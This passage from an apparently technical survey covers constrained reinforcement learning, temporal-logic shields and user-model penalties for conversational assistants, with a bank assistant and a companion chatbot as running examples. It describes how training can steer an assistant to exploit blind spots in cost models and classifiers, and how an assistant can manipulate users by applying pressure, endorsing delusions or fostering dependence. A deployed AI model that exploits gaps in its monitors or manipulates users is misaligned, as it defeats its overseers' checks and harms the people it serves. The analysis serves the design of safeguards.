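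Group labels can be wrong. The classifier in the earlier example was right about only 27% of the users it flagged. If the policy could tell the at-risk members of the flagged group from the rest, a limit of 0.02 for that group would still allow a harm rate of about 7% among them, though this is far better than 100%. The at-risk people whom the classifier missed would remain in the large unflagged group, where a limit on average harm would protect them no better than before.

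Setting a limit for each user avoids the need for groups but requires far more data about each person. Testing the limit directly for Ben would take 150 harmless conversations with him. In practice, the developer would have to predict his risk from people who resemble him, and few people resemble a user with unusual problems. Even if the limit held for every user, the risk would accumulate over repeated conversations. If each conversation carries an independent 2% chance of harm, a person who has 100 conversations has an 87% chance of being harmed at least once. A risk budget for the whole relationship would address this, provided the system kept a record of past risks.

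### Limits on the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Carrara lists it among existing ways to make reinforcement learning avoid risk, though the budgets in the thesis apply to expected cost. For the worst 5% of outcomes,

CVaR = the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of t + E[max(0, C − t)] / 0.05

where C is the cost of an outcome. The best t is the cost that separates the worst 5% from the rest.

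The result depends on whether an outcome is one conversation or one user's average over many conversations. The table compares three policies with the same expected cost.

| Policy | Average | Worst 5% of conversations | Worst 5% of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight inconvenience to everyone, with a cost of 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Serious harm, with a cost of 1, in a random 2% of conversations | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
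| The same serious harm to 2% of users, every time | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Applied to conversations, CVaR distinguishes serious harm from inconvenience. It detects targeting of particular users only when applied to users. Unlike group limits, applying it to users doesn't require labels for vulnerability, but the system must be able to link each person's conversations.

It must also have many conversations per user. The last column shows true long-run averages, and estimates from a few conversations can be badly wrong. If each user has ten conversations, each with an independent 2% chance of harm, about 18% of users will have at least one harmful conversation. The worst 5% of users will then appear to have an average harm rate above 0.10, although every user faces the same 2% risk.

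The choice of 5% matters too. If the policy always harms one user in a thousand, CVaR for the worst 5% of users is only 0.02. With a smaller percentage, the problem would show up, but there would be even fewer cases to estimate it from. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes another method, RAD (2026), which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average.

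### When the cost is wrong

All these limits apply to measured cost. Carrara and colleagues also tested their budgeted policy in a driving simulator, where the cost was the share of time spent in the oncoming lane. With a budget of zero, the policy still had an average cost of about 0.1. They attribute this to an underestimate of future cost, possibly caused by approximations in their learning method.

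For language models, the cost model is another source of error. In Safe RLHF, its accuracy at separating safe from harmful replies was 96% in the first round and about 85% in the next two, when people had added new prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. Training favours replies with high reward and low measured cost, so it can steer the policy towards harms that the cost model misses. The true harm rate could then exceed the measured one by more than the small gap expected if missed harms were spread evenly.

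Suppose the bank's cost model misses half the harm from the engaging strategy, so it measures a harm rate of 0.05 instead of 0.10. The measured rate for a mixture is then 0.01 + 0.04p, and the assistant can use the engaging strategy in three quarters of its conversations before this rate reaches the limit of 0.04. At that point the true harm rate is 0.0775, nearly twice the limit. Chittepu and colleagues' test would not detect the problem, because it relies on the same cost model.

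Some harms, such as missed repayments, will not appear in the transcript. A bank could include them in the cost function, but it would have to wait for them to occur and work out which ones the assistant's advice had caused.

### Harm during training

A CMDP limits the expected harm of the policy that training is meant to find, but not of the policies tried during training. In the earlier example, the assistant was always engaging for the first eight rounds, with a harm rate of 0.10.

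Carrara's method samples both high and low budgets during training. In a simple maze with a safe corridor and a risky but more rewarding one, a system using ordinary exploration mostly explored the risky corridor and learned little about the safe one. Sampling all budgets fixed this, but the system still had to take the risky corridor often enough to learn how risky it was, which is acceptable in a simulation.

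Current algorithms aim to make early training more stable. In *SafeMPO*, Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026) improve the policy's safety in small steps instead of trying to move it straight inside a limit whose location it has not yet learned. They prove that this class of methods converges to the safe set, and report results comparable to or better than highly tuned alternatives. The policy can still violate the limit before it converges. Keerthana and Gupta likewise acknowledge that safe exploration remains difficult to guarantee.

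Starting with a high multiplier can prevent some early harm. If λ began at 10 in the bank example, the assistant would use the plain strategy for the first 19 rounds, with a harm rate of 0.01, before trying the engaging one. The bank would lose some reward in those rounds, and it would need to know beforehand that the plain strategy was safe, including for customers like Ben.

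## Rules on what may be said and when: temporal logic and shields

A limit on average harm allows some harmful conversations if there are few enough of them, but some rules must hold in every conversation. If a bank must find out what customers want before it recommends a product, its assistant breaks the rule every time it recommends one too early. Developers can write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. They can then enforce the rules both during and after training with a shield, which removes or replaces any action that would break one.

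### One rule in linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a sequence of steps. In a dialogue, a step can be one message from the customer and the assistant's reply to it. Propositions are statements that are true or false at each step, and the bank's rule needs two of them:

- ok: the customer's objectives are known.
- rec: the assistant recommends a product.

LTL joins propositions with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), and adds operators for time.

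| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X p | p is true at the next step |
| G p | p is true now and at every later step |
| F p | p is true now or at some later step |
| p U q | q becomes true at some step, and p is true at every step before it |
| p W q | as with U, but q may never become true, and then p must stay true throughout |

The rule that the assistant may not recommend a product until the customer's objectives are known is

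¬rec W ok

With U in place of W, the formula would also require Ben to state his objectives eventually. The assistant can't make him do that, and no finite transcript could prove that this requirement was violated, because he might still state them later. Shields enforce safety properties, whose violations always show up after a finite number of steps and can't be undone. A recommendation made too early is such a violation.

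### From the formula to a shield

Standard software can turn an LTL safety formula into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves once per step. The automaton for this rule has three states, and the table shows which states can follow each one.

| Current state | Objectives unknown, no recommendation | Objectives unknown, recommendation | Objectives known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Waiting | Error | Open |
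| Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Error | Error | Error | Error |

Before each reply, the shield works out where every available action would take the automaton, and removes the ones that lead to Error. Suppose the bank treats a customer's objectives as known once the customer has stated a purpose and an amount:

1. Ben asks for a loan and gives no details. The automaton is in Waiting. The assistant could ask about the purpose, explain how loans work or recommend a product. Recommending leads to Error, so the shield removes it, and the policy chooses between the other two.
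2. The assistant asks about the purpose, and Ben mentions a car. The amount is still missing, so the shield removes the recommendation again.
3. Ben gives an amount of £6,000. The automaton moves to Open, and the shield removes nothing for the rest of the conversation.

If Ana states a purpose and an amount in her opening message, the assistant can recommend a loan immediately. Conversations can therefore differ between customers even though the same rule applies to everyone.

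### Rules that require planning ahead

This rule on its own always leaves the assistant something to say, but a combination of rules may not. Suppose the bank adds two more. After quoting an interest rate, the assistant must give the total cost in its next reply, and it may not give a total until it knows the amount:

G(rate → X total) ∧ (¬total W amount)

If the assistant quotes a rate before Ben has named an amount, and his next message is about something else, every possible reply breaks one of the two rules. The shield therefore has to stop the assistant from quoting the rate in the first place, even though neither rule forbids it at that point.

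Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, find such traps by treating the interaction as a game. One player chooses what the environment does, which here means the customer's message, and the other chooses the system's action. The system wins if the automaton never enters an error state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), explains how to solve the game by working backwards. The algorithm starts with the error states. It adds every state from which the environment could force an error whatever the system did, and repeats this until there is nothing left to add. The remaining states form the safe region. If the game is in state g and the customer has just sent message m, the shield permits the actions

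{a : next state(g, m, a) is in the safe region}

In the bank's game, the state "rate quoted, amount unknown" is dangerous because Ben might change the subject. Quoting the rate before he names an amount leads to that state, so the shield blocks the quote until then. The game treats Ben as an opponent, although he isn't trying to trap the assistant, so that the guarantee holds for every response he might give.

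The game requires an abstraction, which is a simplified model of what the environment can do next. It needs no probabilities and can leave out anything irrelevant to the rules. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank whose valve, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds and can let in two litres a second. Their game has 602 states, and the resulting shield prevents the valve from being opened when the tank holds more than 93 litres. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods can handle environments with billions of states, although real applications may need far more.

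Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built in this way never lets the system break the specification. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, removing an action only if, under the abstraction, a violation could follow whatever the system did next. Both proofs assume that customers behave as the abstraction allows. If a customer does something it rules out, the system wins the game by definition, and the guarantee lapses. For example, if a bank's abstraction assumed that customers never change their minds about the amount, the bank would have no guarantee for a customer who did.

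### Before or after the policy

A shield can act before the policy, by giving it a list of permitted actions, or after it, by replacing a forbidden choice. A shield that acts afterwards can be added to a finished policy whose developers never planned for one, and it suits an LLM, which has no short list of possible replies. Alshiekh and colleagues propose that the policy rank several actions, so that the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one and substitute its own only if all are forbidden. An LLM could similarly write five candidate replies, with a standard question as the fallback.

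Replacing actions complicates learning. If the policy chose to recommend a loan, but the shield substituted a question and the conversation went well, it is unclear which action should get the reward. Könighofer and colleagues advise crediting the replacement. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing the rejected action or giving it the same reward as the replacement. With either approach, the final policy may still choose forbidden actions, so the shield must stay in place after training.

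### Six banking rules in a simulated conversation

In *Learning to Behave*, Den Hengst (2023) tested shields on the simulated bank customers from the personalisation experiments. He and his co-authors took every statement about dealings between a bank and its customers from a real regulatory document and worked with two domain experts to turn these statements into six formulas. The table gives the formulas with the proposition names spelled out.

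| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| After recommending, explain the expected result and check that the customer understands it | G(rec → ((explain ∨ rec) W understood)) |
| After disclosing the customer's profile, don't recommend until the customer has verified it | G(disclose → (¬rec W verified)) |
| Don't depart from the customer's risk profile until the customer confirms | ¬depart W confirmed |
| Don't recommend until the customer's objectives are known | ¬rec W ok |
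| Don't recommend until the assistant has disclosed the customer's profile | ¬rec W disclose |
| Don't recommend until the assistant has explained why it needs to analyse the profile | ¬rec W need |

The formula for explaining results shows how translating a regulation into logic can change its meaning. An assistant that repeated its recommendation at every step would satisfy the formula without explaining anything. The formula also prevents the assistant from answering a question about fees until the customer has understood the result, which the regulators probably did not intend. A proof that the assistant obeys the formulas therefore shows that it follows the regulation only if the formulas express the regulation correctly.

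The assistant had 38 actions to choose from, and 136 yes-or-no features described the state of the conversation, which allows about 10⁴¹ states. The reward was again 20 points for giving the customer the right information, minus one point per turn. All the learners were deep Q-networks. Den Hengst trained each version five times, on 30,000 dialogues each time. The table shows the average results in test dialogues with all six rules.

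| Version | Reward | Correct information | Rule violations | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 5.43 | 65.8% | 80.2% | 7.7 |
| No shield, with progress bonus | 6.43 | 79.6% | 74.0% | 9.5 |
| Shield | −11.93 | 0.0% | 0% | 11.9 |
| Shield and progress bonus | 5.82 | 79.2% | 0% | 10.0 |

Learners without a shield broke the rules most of the time, while the learner with only a shield broke none but never completed the task. Den Hengst attributes this kind of failure to the extra steps the rules impose. Before it can recommend anything, the assistant has to explain why it needs an analysis and disclose the profile, and each of these actions loses the assistant a point. It earns the 20 points that would make these steps worthwhile only through a long, correctly ordered conversation.

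Chance would rarely produce a success. By a rough calculation, a learner that picks uniformly among 38 actions has about a one in 300 chance of taking three particular actions in order, with any others in between, during a 12-turn conversation. The learner in the experiment would succeed by chance even less often, because it acted at random on at most 30% of its turns and the product also had to suit the customer.

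### Rewarding progress along the permitted route

The bonus comes from a method called planning for potential (P4P), which uses the safety game as a map. For each state p of the game, a planner counts the smallest number of steps Δ(p) in which the assistant could reach a goal, here making a recommendation, without breaking a rule. The potential of a state measures how much of that distance the assistant has already covered:

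Φ(p) = c × (Δ(start) − Δ(p))

where c sets the size of the bonus. When the game moves from p to p′, the learner receives

r′ = r + γΦ(p′) − Φ(p)

Suppose the shortest permitted route has three actions: explain the need for an analysis, disclose the profile and recommend a product. With c = 1 and no discounting, explaining the need reduces the distance from three to two and earns a bonus of 1, which cancels the penalty for the turn. The learner no longer has to complete the whole sequence by chance before its progress is rewarded.

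A bonus usually carries the risk that the learner will collect it in place of doing the task. This form of bonus avoids that, because the potentials cancel when added up over a conversation of T turns:

Σ γᵗ(γΦ(pₜ₊₁) − Φ(pₜ)) = γᵀΦ(p_T) − Φ(p₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero when the conversation ends, every policy's total changes by the same amount, −Φ(p₀), so the best policy stays the same. In the three-action example, the assistant earns 1 for the explanation and 1 for the disclosure, then loses 2 when the conversation ends. The same holds in an endless discounted interaction, where γᵀ approaches zero. A developer who leaves the final potential above zero loses this guarantee, as happened with Wan and colleagues' curiosity reward.

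The value of c affects only the speed of learning. Den Hengst tried c = 1, c = 8 and a version that estimated c during training. The values 1 and 8 led to similar final results, but the learner with c = 8 reached them sooner.

### What obeying the rules costs

Safe policies are a subset of all policies, so the best safe policy cannot get more reward than the best unrestricted one. Their rewards are equal only if one of the best unrestricted policies already obeys the rules.

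This is compatible with the table, where the shielded learner with a bonus got more answers right than the learner with neither. The theorem is about the best possible policies, and the learner with neither had not found one. The fairest way to measure how much the rules reduce performance is to compare the two learners with a bonus. Adding the shield lowered the reward from 6.43 to 5.82 and left accuracy almost unchanged, but each reward had a margin of error of nearly 2 points.

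Den Hengst, François-Lavet and colleagues conclude in *Planning for Potential*, a poster about this work, that their method makes the system safe without losing reward. That is a fair description of these results but not something to expect in general, because regulators often forbid behaviour because it is profitable. If the bank rewarded its assistant for the size of each loan, no bonus could make an honest check of Ben's objectives as profitable as skipping it. The theorem also covers only measured reward, and a policy that earns the bank less may well serve Ben better.

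### Where the rules come from

The bank's six rules came from a regulator, but companies and users have rules too. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) propose three tiers for personalised LLMs. National or supranational bodies set restrictions that companies and users cannot change, the company providing the model can add restrictions or requirements, and users tailor the model within those limits. Kirk and colleagues object to letting a small group of paid annotators decide what everyone's model should be like, so they want users to have real choices within limits that society has set.

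The tiers translate naturally into logic:

φ = φ_law ∧ φ_provider ∧ φ_user

Each added formula can only shrink the set of permitted conversations, so a user can make the assistant stricter but cannot cancel a legal duty. Ben could add a rule that the assistant never mentions loans above £5,000. If Ana asked it to stop checking whether she understood the expected result, the formula for that legal duty would still apply.

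Rules from different tiers can conflict. If the law requires a reminder every few hours and a user forbids interruptions, the game may have no safe region, and then no shield exists. The bank would have to drop the user's rule and should tell the user. Separate rules for each user also mean separate shields, and Könighofer and colleagues note that the usual convergence results for learning assume a shield that does not change. Den Hengst and colleagues list changing constraints among their open questions.

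### A timed duty and a ban on manipulation

Some laws on chatbots fit this framework well. California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours of a continuing interaction to take a break, and that it is not human. If each step lasts one minute, a formula for this duty is

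G(minor → F<180 (reminder ∨ ended))

F<180 means "at some point in the next 180 minutes, counting this one". Unlike a plain F, it has a deadline, so a finite record can prove a violation and a shield can enforce it. The automaton only has to count the minutes since the last reminder. When the count reaches its limit, the shield removes every action except the reminder. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026, and the draft published in December 2025 required a similar reminder after two hours of continuous use. To encode that requirement, a developer would replace 180 with 120 and remove the condition about minors.

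The propositions still need definitions. The bank or its lawyers have to decide, for example, whether an interaction continues when a teenager puts the phone down for 20 minutes, and what counts as knowing that a user is a minor. A program can then check the propositions with a clock and an account record.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act is much harder to formalise. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

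The LTL formula G ¬manipulation forbids manipulation at every step but does not define it. An LTL formula gives the same verdict on any two identical sequences of events. Suppose Ana and Ben have identical conversations, in which the assistant plays on a fear of missing out and the customer takes a large loan. Ana had decided on the loan the day before, while Ben would have refused it without the pressure. The assistant changed only Ben's decision, but no record of what was said can show this, because the difference lies in what each customer would have done otherwise. A shield that looked ahead at the user's state would need a model of how replies change people.

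A developer can instead ban particular techniques, such as false deadlines or claims to be human. These rules are worth having, but they cover only the techniques listed. If the assistant's reward depends on sales, training will favour any form of pressure that the list omits. For example, after a ban on "this offer ends today", the assistant might learn to mention that rates have been rising all week.

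### When a classifier decides whether a rule applies

In den Hengst's experiment, the assistant chose from 38 labelled actions, so the shield could identify product recommendations without error. An LLM writes free text, so another model has to classify each reply before the automaton can update its state. Some replies are ambiguous. "Many people in your position are happy with the three-year plan" may or may not be a recommendation. The proof therefore guarantees only that the assistant never sends a reply that the classifier labels as a forbidden recommendation, and the classifier can miss some.

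Small error rates add up over a conversation. Suppose the LLM drafts a forbidden reply on each of 100 turns and the classifier misses each one independently with probability m. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − m)¹⁰⁰.

| Forbidden replies the classifier misses | Chance that at least one of 100 gets through |
|---|---|
| 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% |

If an LLM drafted a forbidden reply on 1% of turns, and the classifier missed 1% of those replies, the chance of a violation in a 100-turn conversation would be about 1%. A bank with 100,000 such conversations could expect about 1,000 of them to contain a violation.

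Real errors aren't independent either, because a classifier that misses one veiled recommendation will probably miss the same wording next time. The chance of at least one violation in a conversation is therefore lower than the formula suggests, but violations will come in clusters. As with a cost model, training can also teach the assistant to exploit these errors, because undetected recommendations let it finish sooner and earn more reward.

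Misclassifying what the customer says can be worse than misclassifying the assistant's reply, because the error persists in the automaton's state. If a classifier wrongly registers that Ben has stated his objectives, the automaton moves to Open and the shield stops applying the rule for the rest of the conversation. With a 1% chance of this error on each turn, the rule would be off after ten turns in nearly 10% of conversations in which the customer had stated no objectives. A bank could reduce this risk by having the assistant read the objectives back and asking the customer to press a button to confirm them. It could also let the assistant offer products only through a form that the shield controls, although the text around the form could still steer Ben towards a particular product.

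Könighofer and colleagues describe shields that accept a small probability of failure and block any action whose estimated risk is above a threshold. They usually cover a limited number of steps, because an event with even a tiny chance at every step will eventually happen if the system runs for ever. They must also keep track of risks the system has already taken. In one example, an action has a 10% chance of leading to a bad state, and the limit is 10% over four steps. Taking the action once is acceptable, but a shield that judged each step separately could allow it all four times, for a total risk of 34%.

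### SafeCtrl-RL: a safeguard that learns

*SafeCtrl-RL* (Orme, Yu and Tan, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to build the safeguard itself. An LLM drafts a reply, and another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gives it a quality score q and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1. If the reply falls short, a learned policy picks one of 11 ways to rewrite the LLM's standing instructions, such as adding a summary of the failed attempts, and the LLM tries again. This repeats until a reply passes or the attempts run out, and the LLM's weights stay fixed throughout.

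The policy's reward for a draft is

r = q⁶s⁴

and drops to zero if any critical safety measure, such as the one for hate or violent content, falls below a threshold of, for example, 0.8. Multiplying the scores prevents a very good answer from making up for a very unsafe one. Above the threshold, however, quality counts for more than safety. A reply with perfect quality and a safety score of 0.8 earns 0.41, while one with perfect safety and a quality score of 0.8 earns 0.26.

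Orme and colleagues tested the method on four small models, two of them deliberately uncensored, with prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The average score, calculated with the same formula, rose from 0.305 without a safeguard to 0.818 with the method. A fixed strategy that always added the raw history of earlier attempts reached 0.807 and beat the learned policy on two of the four models, so most of the gain did not depend on learning which strategy to use. The learned policy's clearer advantage was speed. It needed about 3.7 attempts per prompt, while most fixed strategies needed 4.5 to 5.2.

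These scores combine quality and safety, so they do not show how many harmful replies remained. The same evaluator produced the scores and supplied the reward, and Orme and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold with a different evaluator.

The paper describes the zero reward as a hard safety constraint, but the reward affects only what the policy learns to prefer. If every attempt fails, the last reply can still be unsafe. The developer could add a final check that sends a standard refusal in such cases, which would guarantee that the evaluator had approved every other reply. Repeated attempts would weaken that check. If the evaluator wrongly passes 1% of unsafe replies and the LLM writes five unsafe drafts in a row, the chance that one of them passes is nearly 5%, assuming independent errors.

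SafeCtrl-RL also cannot replace the bank's rules about order. Orme and colleagues tested it on single replies and leave conversations of several turns to future work. An evaluator that scores a reply on its own has no basis for marking down a polite and accurate loan recommendation, even if the assistant has not yet asked Ben what the loan is for.

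## Limits on the predicted effect on the user

A safeguard that scores each reply separately can approve every message in a conversation that leaves the user worse off. Suppose Ben talks to a companion chatbot in the evenings. Over several days, it tells him that it enjoyed hearing about his day, that he can tell it anything, and that it understands why his friends tire him. A reviewer could approve all three messages, even if Ben has stopped calling his friends three months later.

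*Situating Vulnerability* (2026) proposes an ethical governance framework for chatbots that invite people to treat them as caring. It describes cases in which each reply was fluent, warm and appropriate in context, but the whole sequence of replies harmed people through its effects on their beliefs, attachments and ability to act.

### How small effects accumulate

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) fits a statistical model of this build-up to the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. The logs come from the same project as those Moore and colleagues studied. In the model, each message that endorses a delusion raises the odds that later messages will endorse one too, and this effect fades with every turn. If another such message arrives before the effect has faded, the two effects add up.

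The model separates four influences: the user on the chatbot, the chatbot on the user, and each on itself. Users influenced the chatbot strongly but briefly, while the chatbot influenced users less strongly but for longer. On average, the strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. In about a quarter of the chatbot's messages, these earlier messages multiplied the odds of endorsing a delusion by more than seven.

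That influence halves in about 2.5 turns. If the chatbot endorsed the delusion on every turn, the accumulated influence would level off at about four times that of a single message, because 1/(1 − 0.5^(1/2.5)) ≈ 4.1. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful reply, as well as whether it avoids writing one.

A model that included the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the logs significantly better than one that left it out. This shows that the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's later messages, but it does not show that one causes the other. Like Moore and colleagues' percentages, the estimates may not hold for other users.

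Chandra and colleagues found that their simulated user could spiral even when the chatbot made no false claims, so removing false statements would not solve the problem. A developer can instead try to predict how a series of replies will affect the user and limit that effect. This requires a user model, a mathematical description of how a user's state changes in response to the replies.

### Penalising predicted shifts in preferences

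This idea was first tested on recommender systems. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting, before a recommender's release, how it would change its users, and training it to avoid changes that look suspicious.

They describe a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u_t, and each item of content as another list, x_t. The user's engagement with the item is the product of the two:

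r(u_t) = u_t · x_t

Nobody can observe u_t directly, so the team trained a neural network on records of what people had been offered and what they had chosen. The network estimates a user's next preferences, and an assumed formula converts these into a predicted choice. The team then fed each predicted choice back into the network to simulate how the same users' preferences would change under a recommender they had never used.

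The method needs a baseline to judge whether a predicted shift in preferences is bad. Carroll and colleagues use both the user's initial preferences, u₀, and the preferences the user would develop if a recommender picked items at random. They call the changes under the random recommender natural preference shifts, and chose this baseline because such a recommender exposes people to content without steering them.

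The measure of distance asks how much the user would have valued the same items with the baseline preferences. If Ben's new preferences give high scores to items that his old ones would have rejected, the system may have earned its engagement by changing him. The penalised objective adds the baseline scores to the ordinary one:

r(u_t) + ν₁ · r(u₀) + ν₂ · r(u_t natural)

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the weight of each baseline. Suppose, with invented figures, that one policy turns Ben into an enthusiast for speculative investments. His new preferences score its recommendations at 0.9, his initial ones at 0.1 and his natural ones at 0.2. Another policy serves the interests he already has and scores 0.6 on all three. Judged by engagement alone, the first policy wins. With equal weights of 1, it loses by 1.2 to 1.8.

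The team tested the method on simulated users whose preferences drifted towards whatever they expected the recommender to offer. Some preferences made users more predictable, and so easier to satisfy. The table shows total scores over a series of recommendations. In these runs, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users and the team knew the users' true preferences.

| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences | Sum |
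|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Reinforcement learning without a penalty produced the most engagement, but from items that had no value under the users' original preferences. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%. Training with the penalty maximised the sum, so the increase in it is less informative than it looks.

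A real developer would have to rely on the learned user model both to train the recommender and to assess it. The penalty still worked when the recommender was trained on simulated choices, raising the true sum from 3.36 to 15.52. The learned model's estimates, 7.17 without the penalty and 15.15 with it, ranked the two recommenders correctly. But the estimate without the penalty was more than double the true value. This error, the model's largest, favoured the recommender that shifted preferences most, so a developer who set a pass mark could have approved it.

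Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they acknowledge that real preferences probably change in more complicated ways. Users' responses are also harder to predict in dialogue, because they can reply to a chatbot in any words they like, whereas a recommender's users choose from a visible list. The random recommender has no obvious equivalent in conversation. Random replies would be gibberish, and a developer who used another chatbot as the baseline would be treating that chatbot's influence as natural.

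The penalty applies to good changes as well as bad ones, including any that come from a better understanding of the user's interests. Carroll and colleagues warn against systems that try to keep people's preferences from changing. They combine several baselines partly because they don't trust any single one to define a good outcome.

### Removing the reward for changing the user

A developer can stop rewarding the system for changes in the user instead of punishing those changes. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) does this with causal influence diagrams, which show how a system's actions lead to its reward. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) had used such diagrams to find which parts of its environment a system could have an incentive to control.

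A small diagram for the bank's assistant could look like this:

```
          ┌──→ fit of the loan offered ───┐
reply ────┤                               ├──→ reward
          └──→ Ben's attitude to debt ────┘
```

The assistant can earn reward along the upper path by finding a loan that suits Ben, or along the lower path by making him less cautious. A system can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. Removing the arrow that runs from the reply to Ben's attitude therefore removes the incentive to change his attitude.

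Nobody can cut that arrow in real life, since replies will go on affecting Ben. The developer cuts it in the calculation of the reward. Let Z be Ben's attitude. Ordinary training looks for the reply a with the highest value of

E[reward(a, Z after reply a)]

while a path-specific objective uses

E[reward(a, Z after a default reply)]

The default might be a neutral answer. With invented figures, the two objectives favour different replies:

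| Reply | Expected reward with its real effect on Ben | Expected reward with his attitude held at the default |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the repayments on a small loan | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Play down his worries about a large loan | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Playing down Ben's worries raises the assistant's score only because it changes him. The scores in the second column exclude any reward for that change, so the honest explanation scores higher there.

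Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the environment delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. They give political beliefs as an example. Their approach suits cases in which a developer can't say what a person's beliefs should be, but can say that the system should not be rewarded for changing them.

In a simulated example of the method, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still in the way, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long path. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short path.

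That flexibility can be useful, but it limits the protection. If an advertisement makes Ben less cautious, an assistant trained this way may still sell him the large loan. The objective removes the system's incentive to create a weakness but does not stop it from exploiting one that already exists, as the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues did.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in the simulated news service built by Krueger and colleagues, in which users become more interested in whatever they are shown. Removing the reward for changing users' interests slowed the drift in those interests but did not stop it, and caused no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Krueger and colleagues had proposed a remedy that moves each learner to a different group of users at every step. This reduced drift at first but increased it by the end.

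The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that a system with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to influence it harmfully. Beliefs may not be stable under flattery. Suppose a user gives a thumbs-up because agreement is pleasant. The reward doesn't depend on any later change in the user's beliefs, so cutting the path through those beliefs doesn't remove the incentive to agree. As a side effect, the user may become more convinced of a mistake.

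Measurement is also a problem, because nobody can observe how Ben would have responded to a persuasive reply if it had left his attitude unchanged. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot in general identify such effects over more than one step without further assumptions. A developer has to calculate them in a simulation, which again depends on a user model.

### Planning the relationship several turns ahead

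Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, apply a user model to dialogue directly. Their system checks where a reply could lead before sending it. It describes the user's relationship with the chatbot by one of five stages:

1. The user treats the chatbot as a tool.
2. The user attributes thoughts and feelings to it.
3. The user adapts their behaviour to its apparent social role.
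4. Emotional attachment extends into the user's daily life.
5. The chatbot displaces human relationships.

In the experiments, only the fifth stage counts as harm. At each turn, the system picks one of five strategies, and an LLM writes a reply that follows it. The strategies are reinforcing companionship, agreeing with the user, keeping to the task, challenging the user's claims, and redirecting the user towards other people.

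The system cannot observe the stage directly, so it assigns a probability to each stage. It updates these probabilities after every message, using four cues: whether the user attributes an inner life to the chatbot, treats it as a social partner, discloses something vulnerable, or describes it as replacing other people. A single cue is weak evidence, but cues accumulated over several weeks can change the probabilities substantially.

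The system also allows for uncertainty about how this user reacts to replies. It keeps three candidate user models, each with its own belief about the current stage. A plan is a sequence of strategies for the next k turns, which the check assumes will be followed by the most protective strategy until turn L. The plan is admissible if

min over θ of P_θ(no harmful stage in the next L turns) ≥ 1 − δ

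where θ stands for a candidate model and δ is the risk the developer will tolerate. The system may send a reply if at least one admissible plan begins with it. An ordinary shield follows events in the transcript, whereas this one follows an estimate of the user's condition.

### A worked example with three stages

A smaller version, with invented probabilities, shows how the check works. It has three stages: low, middle and harmful. A reinforcing reply moves the user up a stage with probability 0.3 and never down. A protective reply moves the user up a stage with probability 0.05 and down a stage with probability 0.3, except that a user at the low stage cannot move down. A user who reaches the harmful stage counts as harmed from then on. The user starts at the low stage, and the plan covers three turns.

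The table compares a plan with one reinforcing reply and a plan with two.

| | Low | Middle | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first reinforcing reply, both plans | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Then a protective reply | 75.5% | 23% | 1.5% |
| Then another protective reply | 78.6% | 18.7% | **2.65%** |
| Or a second reinforcing reply | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| Then a protective reply | 59.2% | 29.8% | **11.1%** |

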